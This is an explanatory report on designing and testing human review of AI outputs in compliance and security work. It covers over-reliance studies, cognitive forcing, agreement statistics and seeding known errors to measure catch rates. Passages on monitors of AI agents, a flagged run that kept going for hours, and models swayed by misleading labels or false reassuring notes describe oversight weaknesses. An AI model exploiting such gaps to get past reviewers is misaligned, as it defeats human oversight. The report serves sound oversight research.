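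A reviewer has to compare the output with the original source. Deloitte's team gave its AI tool an existing summary of the court case and asked for a shorter one. A reviewer who compared the two summaries could find mistakes that the tool had introduced, but would need the court's own documents to find mistakes that were already in the longer summary.

### Does the evidence show that the control is in place?

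The policy in the example shows what the company intends to do, and the record signed on 30 September shows that one review took place. To show that managers review access every quarter, the company needs a record for each quarter. It also needs proof that someone removed the access that managers rejected. Software can compare the accounts that managers marked for removal with the accounts that still exist. An expert has to decide whether this evidence is enough, and can ask for missing records or have a manager describe the last review.

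When a model drafts a policy, the reviewer should ask whether the company can do what the draft commits it to. The model might write that managers review access every month because that is common in policies. If managers actually review it every quarter, the company will be breaking its own policy as soon as it adopts it. The person who runs the reviews would notice this at once, but a lawyer who checks only the wording might miss it.

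#### A test on 90 controls

Bhaladhare's master's thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (2026), tested how well a model judges compliance evidence. Bhaladhare invented three organisations that used AI systems and wrote policies, risk registers and monitoring data for them. The model scored 30 controls at each organisation from 0 (nothing in place) to 5. Two people, one with experience of security audits in academic research and one from industry, scored the same 90 controls without seeing the model's scores.

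The two assessors gave the same score on 65 controls (72%), and the model came within half a point of their average on 73 (81%). These figures don't show that the model agreed with the assessors more than they agreed with each other, because the second test is looser. If one assessor gives a 3 and the other a 4, they disagree, but a model that gives either score is within half a point of the average. The totals are also only approximate, because the thesis reports inconsistent scores for the third organisation. In one place 29 of its controls score 4 and the remaining one scores 5, while elsewhere several score 1 or 3.

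The individual disagreements are more informative. For two controls, the organisation had described what it did but supplied no documents. Both assessors found the description plausible and gave a 3, while the model gave a 1. A strict auditor might well have given a 1 too. In another case, Bhaladhare deliberately supplied the wrong kind of document. The model gave a 3 because parts of the document seemed relevant, while both assessors gave a 2.

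Some low scores resulted from missing or unreadable evidence rather than from judgement. Three Word files reached the model as unreadable code. For seven controls, the person running the session failed to upload the right evidence even though it existed. Before questioning a low score, a reviewer should check which files the model received and whether it could read them.

The person running the session could override any score but changed only two, both because of unreadable files. Yet the model's scores differed from the assessors' average by more than half a point on 17 controls. A low override rate is therefore poor evidence that a model's scores match what other experts would give. These figures don't give a catch rate, because the average of two opinions isn't a known right answer.

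### Is the rating right?

If competent assessors disagree, a rating can be "accurate" only relative to a particular person or an agreed standard. Bhaladhare's two assessors agreed on 72% of controls, so a model that matched one of them on every control would have been only 72% accurate when judged against the other.

#### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

When two assessors judge the same 200 controls, the percentage on which they agree can be misleading, because they would agree on some of them by chance.

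| | Second assessor: compliant | Second assessor: not compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: compliant | 145 | 15 | 160 |
| First assessor: not compliant | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

They agree on 170 of 200 controls, or 85%. But each marks 80% of controls compliant. If they did so at random, both would mark a control compliant 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both would reject it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Chance alone would therefore produce 68% agreement.

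**Cohen's kappa** measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two people achieve:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These assessors achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance. The table shows that of the 55 controls that at least one assessor rejected, both rejected only 25.

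Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If each assessor marked 190 of the 200 controls compliant and they agreed on 184, raw agreement would rise to 92% but kappa would fall to about 0.16. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, cite a warning that kappa can be misleadingly low when one category dominates. In this example the low kappa reflects a real problem, because the assessors agree on only 2 of the 18 controls that either of them rejects. Reporting the whole table along with kappa is safest.

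Before a company judges a model or a reviewer, it can check how closely its own experts agree. Two experts rate a sample of controls separately, then discuss the ones they rated differently. Often the scale is too vague, and they can tighten it, for example by defining a 4 as "records for four consecutive quarters, and proof that rejected access was removed". A third person can settle any remaining disagreements. If agreement, measured by kappa, is still low, it would be more honest to report a range, such as "3 or 4".

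#### Using a second model to check the rating

The evidence for relying on a second model as a checker is weak, although it costs less than a second expert. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) built a system that monitors whether a chatbot's answers follow rules such as the AI Act and the GDPR. Four small models judged 49 exchanges by answering four yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the response stated its limitations. Averaged over three question orders, the models' answers matched manual annotations between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, while random guessing would match 50% of the time.

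Changing the order of the questions cut one model's agreement on data privacy from 77.5% to 52.5%. In a separate test of four models, the one that agreed least with the annotations had the highest rate of explanations that fitted its scores (92.7%), so a coherent explanation did not indicate a correct verdict. Dussert distinguishes reliability (consistency) from validity (whether the model detects real violations). For example, a model that marks everything compliant is perfectly reliable but detects no violations.

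These figures probably understate what a current large model can do, because Dussert chose models small enough to run on a laptop. Each type of rule also had only about ten cases, and experts have not yet validated the annotations. But a company could easily copy the method by testing its own checking model on cases with known answers and asking the questions in several orders.

In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) gave four leading models maps of the routes an attacker could take through a network, a list of security controls and a budget, and had them choose which controls to buy. On the simpler maps, the models' choices came close to the best possible ones, which the researchers calculated with an optimisation program. Models then rated anonymous plans from 1 (very bad) to 6 (excellent). The best plan averaged 4.82 and a deliberately poor one averaged 1.76.

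When Malacaria and Zhang renamed the poor plan "optimal defender" without changing anything else, its average rose to 3.44. In another version, they asked for numerical scores and left out the instruction to judge plans by how much they reduced risk. The mislabelled plan then beat the best one in 71% of comparisons. The calculation of the "best" plan uses assumed figures for how well each control works, but the label's effect doesn't depend on those figures because the poor plan was the same each time.

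In the access example, showing a second model "Rating: 4 out of 5" may bias its output in the same way. The company should remove the first rating, along with labels such as "approved", and give the second model only the evidence, the scale and a specific question.

Having a model play several experts is no substitute for asking the experts themselves. For *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026), six SOC professionals answered a survey about the use of AI in their workplaces. Six models then played each professional ten times. The professionals' answers varied widely, while the models' answers tended to be moderate and generic and rarely matched those of the people they were imitating.

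The comparison is somewhat unfair because a model can't know what tools a particular SOC has installed. The sample of people was also tiny, and the models were old. But the models did no better when asked to reproduce annual, profession-wide surveys of SOC staff from 2017 to 2025. Their answers barely reflected how the real ones had changed. So if a company asks ten simulated experts to rate a risk and gets similar ratings, it has learned little about whether real experts would agree.

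### Is anything missing?

Omissions are the hardest errors to see because all the other checks start from something the model wrote. Suppose that, in the example, the quarterly review doesn't cover contractors and nobody has reviewed access to an old payroll database for two years. The article, the policy and the signed record are all genuine, so a reviewer could check every citation and still accept "Gaps: none".

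Who can find an omission depends on where the missing information is:

- **In the regulation.** If the assessment skips a requirement, software can find it by comparing the assessment with the full list of articles.
- **In the company's documents.** If a contract mentions contractors' accounts and the assessment doesn't, a second model may find them. It should read the documents without seeing the assessment and list everything about access, so that a person can compare the two.
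- **Outside the documents.** If no document mentions the payroll database, a scan of the company's network might reveal it. Otherwise the company depends on someone who remembers that it exists.

#### When a case doesn't fit the list

A fixed list of requirements can itself hide a problem. In the nearest large test of this, which comes from humanitarian work, Marston and colleagues used 150 invented interview transcripts in which refugees described their needs. Two experienced people chose the main need in each transcript from nine categories, such as food, education or "other", and a lead researcher settled their disagreements. The researchers then tested 46 configurations of 20 models on the same task, running each configuration seven times per transcript.

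Of the 46 configurations, 32 reached 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that, like kappa, corrects for chance. The best configuration matched the human standard on 92.6% of transcripts. Extended reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.65 to 0.84.

The models did worse on needs outside the named categories. Of 14 of the best configurations that the researchers looked at closely, none coded more than 91% of the 40 "other" transcripts correctly. Marston and colleagues warn that models tend to choose the nearest named category instead. Six of the 14 were also weak at recognising discrimination. If someone couldn't get medical treatment because of who they were, these models tended to record a need for medical treatment. A compliance model could make a similar mistake by filing an unusual problem under the closest requirement, where it looks minor.

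These results may not carry over directly to compliance work. The two people disagreed on only 5.3% of transcripts, far less often than Bhaladhare's assessors, probably because choosing a main topic is easier than judging whether evidence is sufficient. An AI model also wrote the transcripts. KoboToolbox, the organisation behind the study, offers AI coding in its product.

#### What the studies did not test

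All these studies compare models with people or with a calculated answer. None gave reviewers model-written compliance assessments containing known errors and counted how many they caught. The trial in which people checked court filings against a list of requirements comes closer, but its AI assistant helped people check documents that others had written. The studies therefore provide no catch rate for governance documents and no direct evidence of how often a compliance officer would notice the missing contractors.

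#### Choosing where to look for omissions

Marston and colleagues recommend light checks on the categories that models handle well and systematic review of those they handle badly. A compliance team could do something similar by listing the requirements where an undiscovered gap would do the most harm. Someone who knows the systems would then read the original documents for each of these, even if the model found no gaps. In the example, that person would need the access policy, the review records and a current list of systems and account holders, and the check might take half a day. Few companies have time to do this for every requirement, so the reviewer should record which ones nobody has checked for omissions.

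## Designing the review so that people judge for themselves

In most of the reviews described so far, people saw the model's answer before forming their own. An organisation can change that order. It can also decide what the screen shows, whether a second model helps with the check, and what conditions the reviewers work under. There is much less experimental evidence about working conditions than about the other three choices.

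### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

**Cognitive forcing** means arranging a task so that people have to think about it before they can accept a suggestion. It was used in medicine before it was applied to AI, for example by having doctors pause or rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 people recruited online. Each person looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions but picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first and could then change their answer, or had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. These three forcing designs did about equally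 well, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than they would have alone. Overall accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing. Forcing therefore seems to have raised the false override rate as well as the catch rate, which may be worthwhile for a team mainly worried about missed attacks.

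Deciding first can also make people cling to their own opinion, as the radiologists did when they gave the AI's estimates too little weight.

The extra step takes time and is unpopular. A 30-second wait on each of the 881 cleared emails in the phishing example would add more than seven hours to a job of about 29 hours. Buçinca and colleagues found that people rated the forcing designs as more complex. The people who trusted and liked the system most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. If a company asks its analysts which screen they prefer, it may remove the extra step even though it works.

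The effect does not always hold. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence with recommendations from an AI. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that the recommendations caused, especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In the meal experiment, too, people who enjoy such thinking benefited more.

A well-chosen question may work better than a delay. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before judging its draft. Some answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some about what would happen if a key step changed, some both, and some neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental effort. Asking both kinds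 did no better and may have done harm. Participants considered the "what if" questions more helpful, so here too their preferences did not show what worked best. Someone reviewing an agent's plan to delete inactive customers could answer "What does this plan assume about how customers use their accounts?", which might remind them that some customers order by telephone.

### Verdict, confidence, reasoning or evidence

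#### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared several kinds of help on a task much like checking the claims in a report (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). They collected 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini model had written for real users. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled each one accurate or inaccurate.

The researchers also built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

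The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and people recruited online, working without help, were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while a majority vote of several people reached 71.3%. Using people's votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest was 89.3% accurate, better than either alone. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using these same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

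They then gave nine groups different parts of the AI's output and a tenth group no help, with about 72 people in each. The table shows the average person's accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
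| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict alone | No clear change | Higher | Lower, but possibly by chance |
| Verdict and confidence score | No clear change | Higher | Clearly lower |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| All of these and the confidence score | No clear change | 84% | Clearly lower |
| Two opposing arguments, each with a verdict | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

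The 45% figure follows from the others in its row. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI was right but much worse than unaided people when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Only quotations with search results helped people when the AI was right without hurting them when it was wrong. People over-relied on the AI's verdicts even though every screen with AI help warned that the information could be misleading.

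The evidence for over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. The gain of six percentage points was the only significant improvement among nine comparisons, so chance may have contributed to it. Quotations also did not clearly outperform most of the other displays.

When people who were shown quotations voted on the difficult sentences, the combined accuracy of people and AI rose to 91.3%. But that round was open to people who had taken part before, so practice may explain some of the improvement. In a later round with practised people, individual accuracy without help on all 1,918 sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer made a clear difference: combined accuracy was 90.5% with them and 90.3% without. Showing everything, including the verdict and confidence score, lowered individual accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A display that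 helps new reviewers may therefore be useless or harmful once they have had practice.

Jain and colleagues also offered some people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. The bonus did not clearly raise overall accuracy or reduce over-reliance on the verdicts.

The AI's confidence score was useful for deciding which sentences people should check, but showing people the score did not help. A company can use the score to choose which outputs people review without showing it to them.

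#### When explanations help

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) seems to conflict with these results. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, explanations reduced over-reliance across five studies with 731 people, but only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

The conflict largely disappears once we separate explanations that show the evidence from explanations that only describe it. Suppose a model states that a company reviews access every quarter. If the screen shows the relevant sentence from the policy, the reviewer can compare the two in seconds. If it shows a paragraph beginning "Several documents confirm that...", the reviewer has to open the documents to check this second claim, which is most of the original work. A verdict beside that paragraph makes it easy to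 skip the work. An explanation is therefore likely to help if it makes checking easier, and to cause over-reliance if it only makes the answer more convincing. This difference could also be one reason why pooled studies disagree about explanations.

Neither experiment tested this account directly, and one result complicates it. People took longer with quotations than with no help, possibly because the quotations gave them more material worth reading or links worth following. The AI's reasoning was also wrong most often on the difficult sentences, which made it look worse than it would on ordinary cases.

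Leaving out part of an explanation is another way to make people think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest route through a network and 210 who corrected errors in short texts. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. But *AI Watchdog* reports that partial solutions worked less well than complete ones, so withholding useful evidence from a reviewer is hard to justify.

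Reviewers of alerts need a list of the agent's searches as well as quotations from the log, because a model can quote its sources exactly and still select the wrong passages.

### Help from a second model

If the reviewer lacks the knowledge to judge an output, a company might have a model argue both sides or suggest what to look up. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested both ideas in *Confirmation bias*. **Confirmation bias** is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban (an invented language), so most participants knew little about them. Each question had two possible answers.

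#### Arguments for both answers

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. For each one, they made a guess, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and then gave a final answer. The model's answer was right for three of the four. Before the discussion, half of the participants also read arguments that GPT-4 had written for each answer.

People were right 55% of the time before the discussion and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by accepting every answer the model gave. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments helped on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

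Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's answer was wrong, a catch rate of 37.5%. The overall score implies a false override rate of about 18%. Reviewers with these rates raise accuracy only if the model is wrong more than about 32% of the time. The catch rate also overstates how often participants caught the error themselves, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to the right answer during the discussion.

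#### Guidance on what to research

The second experiment gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they recorded a first guess, read an answer written by GPT-4 (the June 2023 version), and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew the AI was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of questions to research, written by the same model. For a translation into Lojban, for example, the first question was about the exact meaning of the one word that differed between the two options.

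The guidance did not improve their judgement. People with it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. In the first of two waves, the group with guidance did slightly but significantly worse. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help, so a newer model might do better, though its errors would probably also be harder to find.

Each participant spent up to 16 hours on research, but on average they did no better than if they had accepted every answer, which would again have scored 75%. After their research, people were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Confirming the many true statements in a long answer can raise someone's confidence in a false conclusion. For example, an analyst could become more confident in a wrong alert summary after confirming that it gives the right employee, office and laptop, even though none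 of these shows who was using the account.

Both experiments had people guess first, a form of cognitive forcing, but this did not protect them, probably because their guesses contained little information. In the meal experiment, people working alone found the right ingredient in 49% of the meals that the AI got wrong, compared with about 10% for random guessing, whereas first guesses in these two experiments were barely better than a coin toss. Deciding first is useful only for reviewers who know enough to form a reliable opinion.

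A separate group of ten people did the same research without AI and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied far more, and two of them beat all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but seeing the AI's answers may bring both good and bad reviewers closer to the AI's own accuracy.

#### Why two checkers can share an error

Suppose an agent investigates an alert, searches the wrong hour of the log and writes "no unusual log-ins found". A second model and an analyst read that summary and agree that the alert should be closed. Neither searches the log, so all three opinions depend on the agent's mistaken search.

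Suppose 40 of 100 wrong summaries leave out the decisive record, so nobody could recognise the error from the summary. If each reader independently catches half of the other 60, each reader catches 30% of all the wrong summaries.

| Readers of the summary | Errors missed if all mistakes were independent | Errors actually missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 49 | 55 |
| 5 | 17 | 42 |

No number of readers can bring the last column below 40. A single person who opens the log could.

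Language models also accept reassuring evidence too easily. *Trusting the Tool* tested models that look for flaws in code using notes from an analysis program. When the researchers added a false note that a safety check was present, the share of real flaws the models found fell by up to 19 percentage points. The models disputed false alarms far more often than false reassurances. Analysts in the phishing trial were also more willing to accept "harmless" verdicts, so a person and a model may both have this weakness, as well as relying on the same source.

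Telling the models to treat the notes as unproven did not reliably help. Checking each note against the code in a separate step, then showing the model which notes were false, raised one model's accuracy by 12 points. Another model improved less, and its gain could have been due to chance. A company that wants a second model to check an alert should therefore give it the original log and one claim at a time.

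### The people who review

#### Time, expertise and authority

All these designs depend on reviewers having time to think. An analyst who has 72 seconds for each case can't write down an opinion, read the evidence and then compare both with the model's answer. Adding these steps to a full queue would probably produce careless first opinions, so a company needs to shorten the queue before it redesigns the review screen.

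Reviewers also need to know the subject, and they don't always notice when a question falls outside their expertise. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, describe professionals who come to rely on AI reasoning they can't judge in neighbouring fields. A network specialist might approve a model's reading of a data protection law because it uses familiar terms. They propose giving the model a profile of what the user knows, so that it adds more warnings outside the user's field. The model did adjust its warnings to the profile, but the test involved no users, so whether the warnings would improve decisions is unknown.

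The experiments provide little evidence about reviewers' authority to reject an answer, because participants could do so without consequences for themselves. At work, a rejection may mean filling in a form, annoying a colleague or missing a target. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage careful checking and choosing reviewers who do not benefit from approval. Letting a rejection take effect immediately, without a manager's agreement, would also help.

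#### Does using AI weaken the skills that review needs?

Mitchell and colleagues sum up their version of Bainbridge's argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". The idea is plausible, but much of the evidence for it is indirect.

- **Measurements.** Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that recorded people's brain activity and found weaker connections between brain regions in those who used a language model to write essays. That is a measured difference, but it isn't a measure of how well anyone finds errors in a security report.
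- **Reports of effort.** Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which people with more confidence in AI put less effort into critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves kept checking. A correlation of this kind can't show that AI use caused the difference.
- **Personal accounts.** Some of the evidence of boredom and lost attention comes from a programmer's blog and an anonymous post on Reddit. These show that the experience exists, but not how common it is.

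The Google DeepMind study is a partial counterexample. The people in its pool were more accurate at unaided fact-checking in the last round than in the first, even though many had worked with AI help in between. The study can't show what AI help did to their skills, because the rounds did not include exactly the same people and some had practised on other fact-checking tasks. But it suggests that regular practice with a clear task can build skill even when AI is part of the work.

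A company can have its analysts handle one case in 20 without the model. This gives them some practice and lets the company measure whether their unaided accuracy falls over a year. A fall would be far better evidence about that team than any essay experiment.

#### Which remedies have been tested

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies but test none of them in their paper. The table compares the main remedies with results from other work.

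| Proposal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reviewers record their own view first | Tested: less over-reliance in Buçinca and colleagues, little protection in Recchia and colleagues |
| Reviewers choose whether to see the AI's answer | Tested: about the same effect as deciding first |
| Reviewers answer a question about assumptions | Tested on writing plans: less over-reliance |
| The agent asks before important actions | Tested: people who faced many prompts stopped few dangerous commands |
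| Reviewers learn to recognise biases | Tested in medicine: less effective than prompts at the moment of decision |
| People rotate between tasks, or between aided and unaided work | Research from 1996 on monitoring automated systems, before language models |
| Reviewers take enforced breaks and share long tasks in shifts | No results reported for reviewing language models |
| Reviewers regularly do the work without AI | No results reported for reviewing language models |
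| The company tracks whether reviewers seek more evidence when stakes rise | New and untested |
| The company tracks whether the agent's writing style changes as reviewers tire | New and untested |

Breaks and rotation are still sensible, because they take little effort and there is good evidence that attention fades. Tracking reviewers' behaviour deserves more caution. Mitchell and colleagues themselves describe it as workplace surveillance, and note that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know that the company counts their requests for evidence could make unnecessary ones.

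### One alert screen, before and after

The email from the first section is presented as an invoice from a known supplier. Suppose it also gives new bank details, so the company's rules require an analyst to review it even though the model labels it harmless with 98% confidence.

| Part of the screen | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Top | "Harmless, 98% confidence" in green | The email itself |
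| Support | A paragraph that describes a routine invoice from a known supplier | Facts from the company's own records: the bank account differs from the one last paid |
| Searches | Hidden | Each search and its result: "Orders from this supplier since April: 0 records" |
| Decision | A large "Approve" button; rejecting opens a form for the manager | "Harmless", "Malicious" and "Need more information" in the same size, with space for a one-line reason |
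| Model's verdict | Visible from the start | Appears after the analyst decides |

An analyst using the old screen might still catch the fraud if they remember the dispute with this supplier, but nothing there would remind them of it. The new screen shows the changed account and the missing orders, which give even someone who has never heard of the dispute a reason to choose "Need more information" and call the accounts department.

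The model's verdict is still useful here because the email reached the analyst due to its high stakes, not because the model was unsure. If the analyst marks the email as malicious and then sees that the model judged it "harmless", the system holds the email and passes it to a second analyst, who sees the records but neither opinion. For emails that reach a person because the model had low confidence, the Google DeepMind results support leaving out the model's verdict.

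Each part of this design draws on some evidence, but nobody has tested the whole screen. The new screen is also slower. If a review takes four minutes instead of 72 seconds, an analyst can handle 120 emails in an eight-hour shift instead of 400. Without adding analysts, a company could use the new screen only for the emails that would do the most harm, such as those asking for a payment or a password.

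## Testing whether the reviewers catch errors

A company won't know whether the new alert screen helps analysts catch more errors until it runs a test. It can do this by placing outputs it knows are wrong in the queue and counting how many the reviewers stop. Few organisations run such tests. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, reports that human oversight is the safeguard researchers in its field propose most often, but also the one they evaluate least. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of the most advanced models have begun to test the automated monitors that watch their agents, but none has run or published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

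### What approval rates leave out

Most review software records how often reviewers approve or override outputs and how long they take. Suppose three reviewers each check 1,000 outputs and approve 97% of them.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a good model | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Rejects at random, with the same model | 30 | 1 | 29 | 3% |
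| Hurried, with a weaker model | 150 | 30 | 0 | 20% |

The override rate is 3% in every row, so it doesn't distinguish the reviewers either. Comparing it with the model's error rate helps a little. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write and attack software, argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. Similarly, the hurried reviewer rejected 3% of outputs when 15% were wrong, so they caught at most a fifth of the errors. But the reviewer who rejects outputs at random passes this check perfectly.

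Time per item has a similar weakness. A very short time rules out a careful check, but a slow reviewer may be looking at the wrong things. In the Microsoft phishing trial, Bono found no clear difference in total time between analysts who saw the agent's verdicts and those who didn't, but those who saw them missed far more of the threats the agent had wrongly cleared.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends testing reviewers' power explicitly, including whether they could actually have changed the outcome.

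### Setting up the test

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 outputs a week.

1. **Collect realistic errors.** The best source is the model's own past mistakes, from incidents, corrections and audits. An expert confirms that each one is wrong. If there are too few, the company can alter real outputs, as Bono did, making sure that nothing in the false explanation obviously contradicts the case. It also needs past outputs that it knows are correct, because errors alone can't reveal false overrides.

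2. **Seed them where they can do no harm.** Each seeded output looks live but connects to nothing, so accepting it closes no case and runs no command. In the study of 1,053 testers, only the text on the screen changed. Someone outside the team keeps a list, in case an analyst starts warning colleagues about an attack that never happened.

3. **Record catches, false overrides and delays.** A catch may come too late to help. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued until 2.5 hours after that.

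4. **Have a second person review a sample blind.** This person sees the original evidence but not the first reviewer's decision, and a third person settles disagreements. Unlike seeding, blind review can find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

5. **Compare three arrangements.** The company runs the same set of past cases through the model alone, people alone, and people with the model. It assigns cases to people at random, and nobody sees the same case twice.

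Airports have long used seeding as a routine test. Threat image projection adds stored X-ray pictures of weapons to the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was artificial. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it. US clinical laboratories do something similar, processing samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples.

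At 2%, the company in the example would seed 20 errors a week. Where it inserts them determines what it measures. Suppose it adds 90 wrong verdicts before its routing rule, the rule accepts 30 automatically, and reviewers catch 42 of the 60 that reach them. The reviewers' catch rate is 70%, but the whole system stops only 47% of the errors. Better reviewers would still never see the 30 that the rule accepted. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose planting flaws across all of an agent's activity and measuring the share that gets past both monitors and people.

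### How many cases are enough

A catch rate of 42 out of 60 is an estimate, because another 60 errors would probably give a different result. The Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If reviewers catch 42 of 60 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 57% to 80%. The interval would be wider if two or three people reviewed most of the seeded errors, since their habits might not be typical of the team.

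| What the company wants to know | Seeded errors needed |
|---|---|
| The catch rate, to within about 11 percentage points | 60 |
| The catch rate, to within about 6 points | 240 |
| Whether the catch rate has fallen from 70% to 50% | About 90 before and 90 after |
| Whether a new screen raises it from 70% to 80% | About 290 with each screen |

The last two rows give a four-in-five chance of detecting the change. Confirming a small improvement takes many seeded errors, so a company should first test changes it expects to have a large effect.

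Blind review often finds no errors, so it needs an upper bound on the error rate, just as a confidence threshold does. If a second person checks 300 randomly chosen outputs that reviewers accepted, and all 300 are right, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because at a 1% error rate the chance of finding no errors would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). As a rule of thumb, when no errors are found, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of outputs checked.

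This limit assumes that the second person recognises every error. If they catch only 70%, it rises to about 1.4%. It could be higher still, because people tend to miss the same things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier experiments in which a second searcher usually missed the targets that the first had missed.

### Keeping, redesigning, narrowing or dropping the review

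Testing is of little use if nobody acts on the results. The US government's audit office told the airport security agency to collect complete data from its tests of X-ray operators, analyse the data nationally, and track whether it carried out the recommendations from covert tests (GAO, 2016).

The company puts the results into the error formula from earlier to turn them into a decision. Suppose its reviewers caught 42 of 60 seeded errors and wrongly changed 12 of 600 correct outputs, a false override rate of 2% (interval 1.1% to 3.5%). Review then raises accuracy if the model is wrong more than about 2.8% of the time. This threshold rises to 5.8% with the least favourable ends of both intervals and falls to 1.4% with the most favourable ends.

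Review clearly raises accuracy if the model is wrong 10% of the time, but lowers it if the model is wrong 1% of the time. For error rates between 1.4% and 5.8%, the test is too small to show whether review raises or lowers accuracy. A team that fears missed attacks should repeat the calculation with its own weights for each type of error.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Review prevents more harm than it adds, even with the least favourable figures | Keep it |
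| People catch many more of the same errors when they work without the model | Redesign it, for example by hiding the verdict until they decide |
| Review works for some kinds of output but not others | Narrow it to those kinds |
| Review adds more harm than it prevents, even with the most favourable figures, and people working alone do no better | Drop it and use another safeguard, such as a limit on what the agent can do |

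An overall catch rate can hide that a review works well on only some kinds of cases and should be limited to those. For example, the 42 catches might be 27 out of 30 fraudulent invoices but only 15 out of 30 stolen-password alerts. The intervals, 74% to 97% and 33% to 67%, don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The company could keep the check on invoices and give the password alerts to people with access to better logs.

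If the law requires human review, the company can't drop the review after a poor result and has to redesign it instead. The company should set the thresholds before it sees the results. Otherwise, a manager who likes the current arrangement can argue that catching 50% of errors is good enough.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

The **prevalence effect** is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes an experiment in which volunteers searched for the same 20 weapons in a set of either 40 or 1,000 bags. They missed about 20% of the weapons in the small set and about 40% in the large one.

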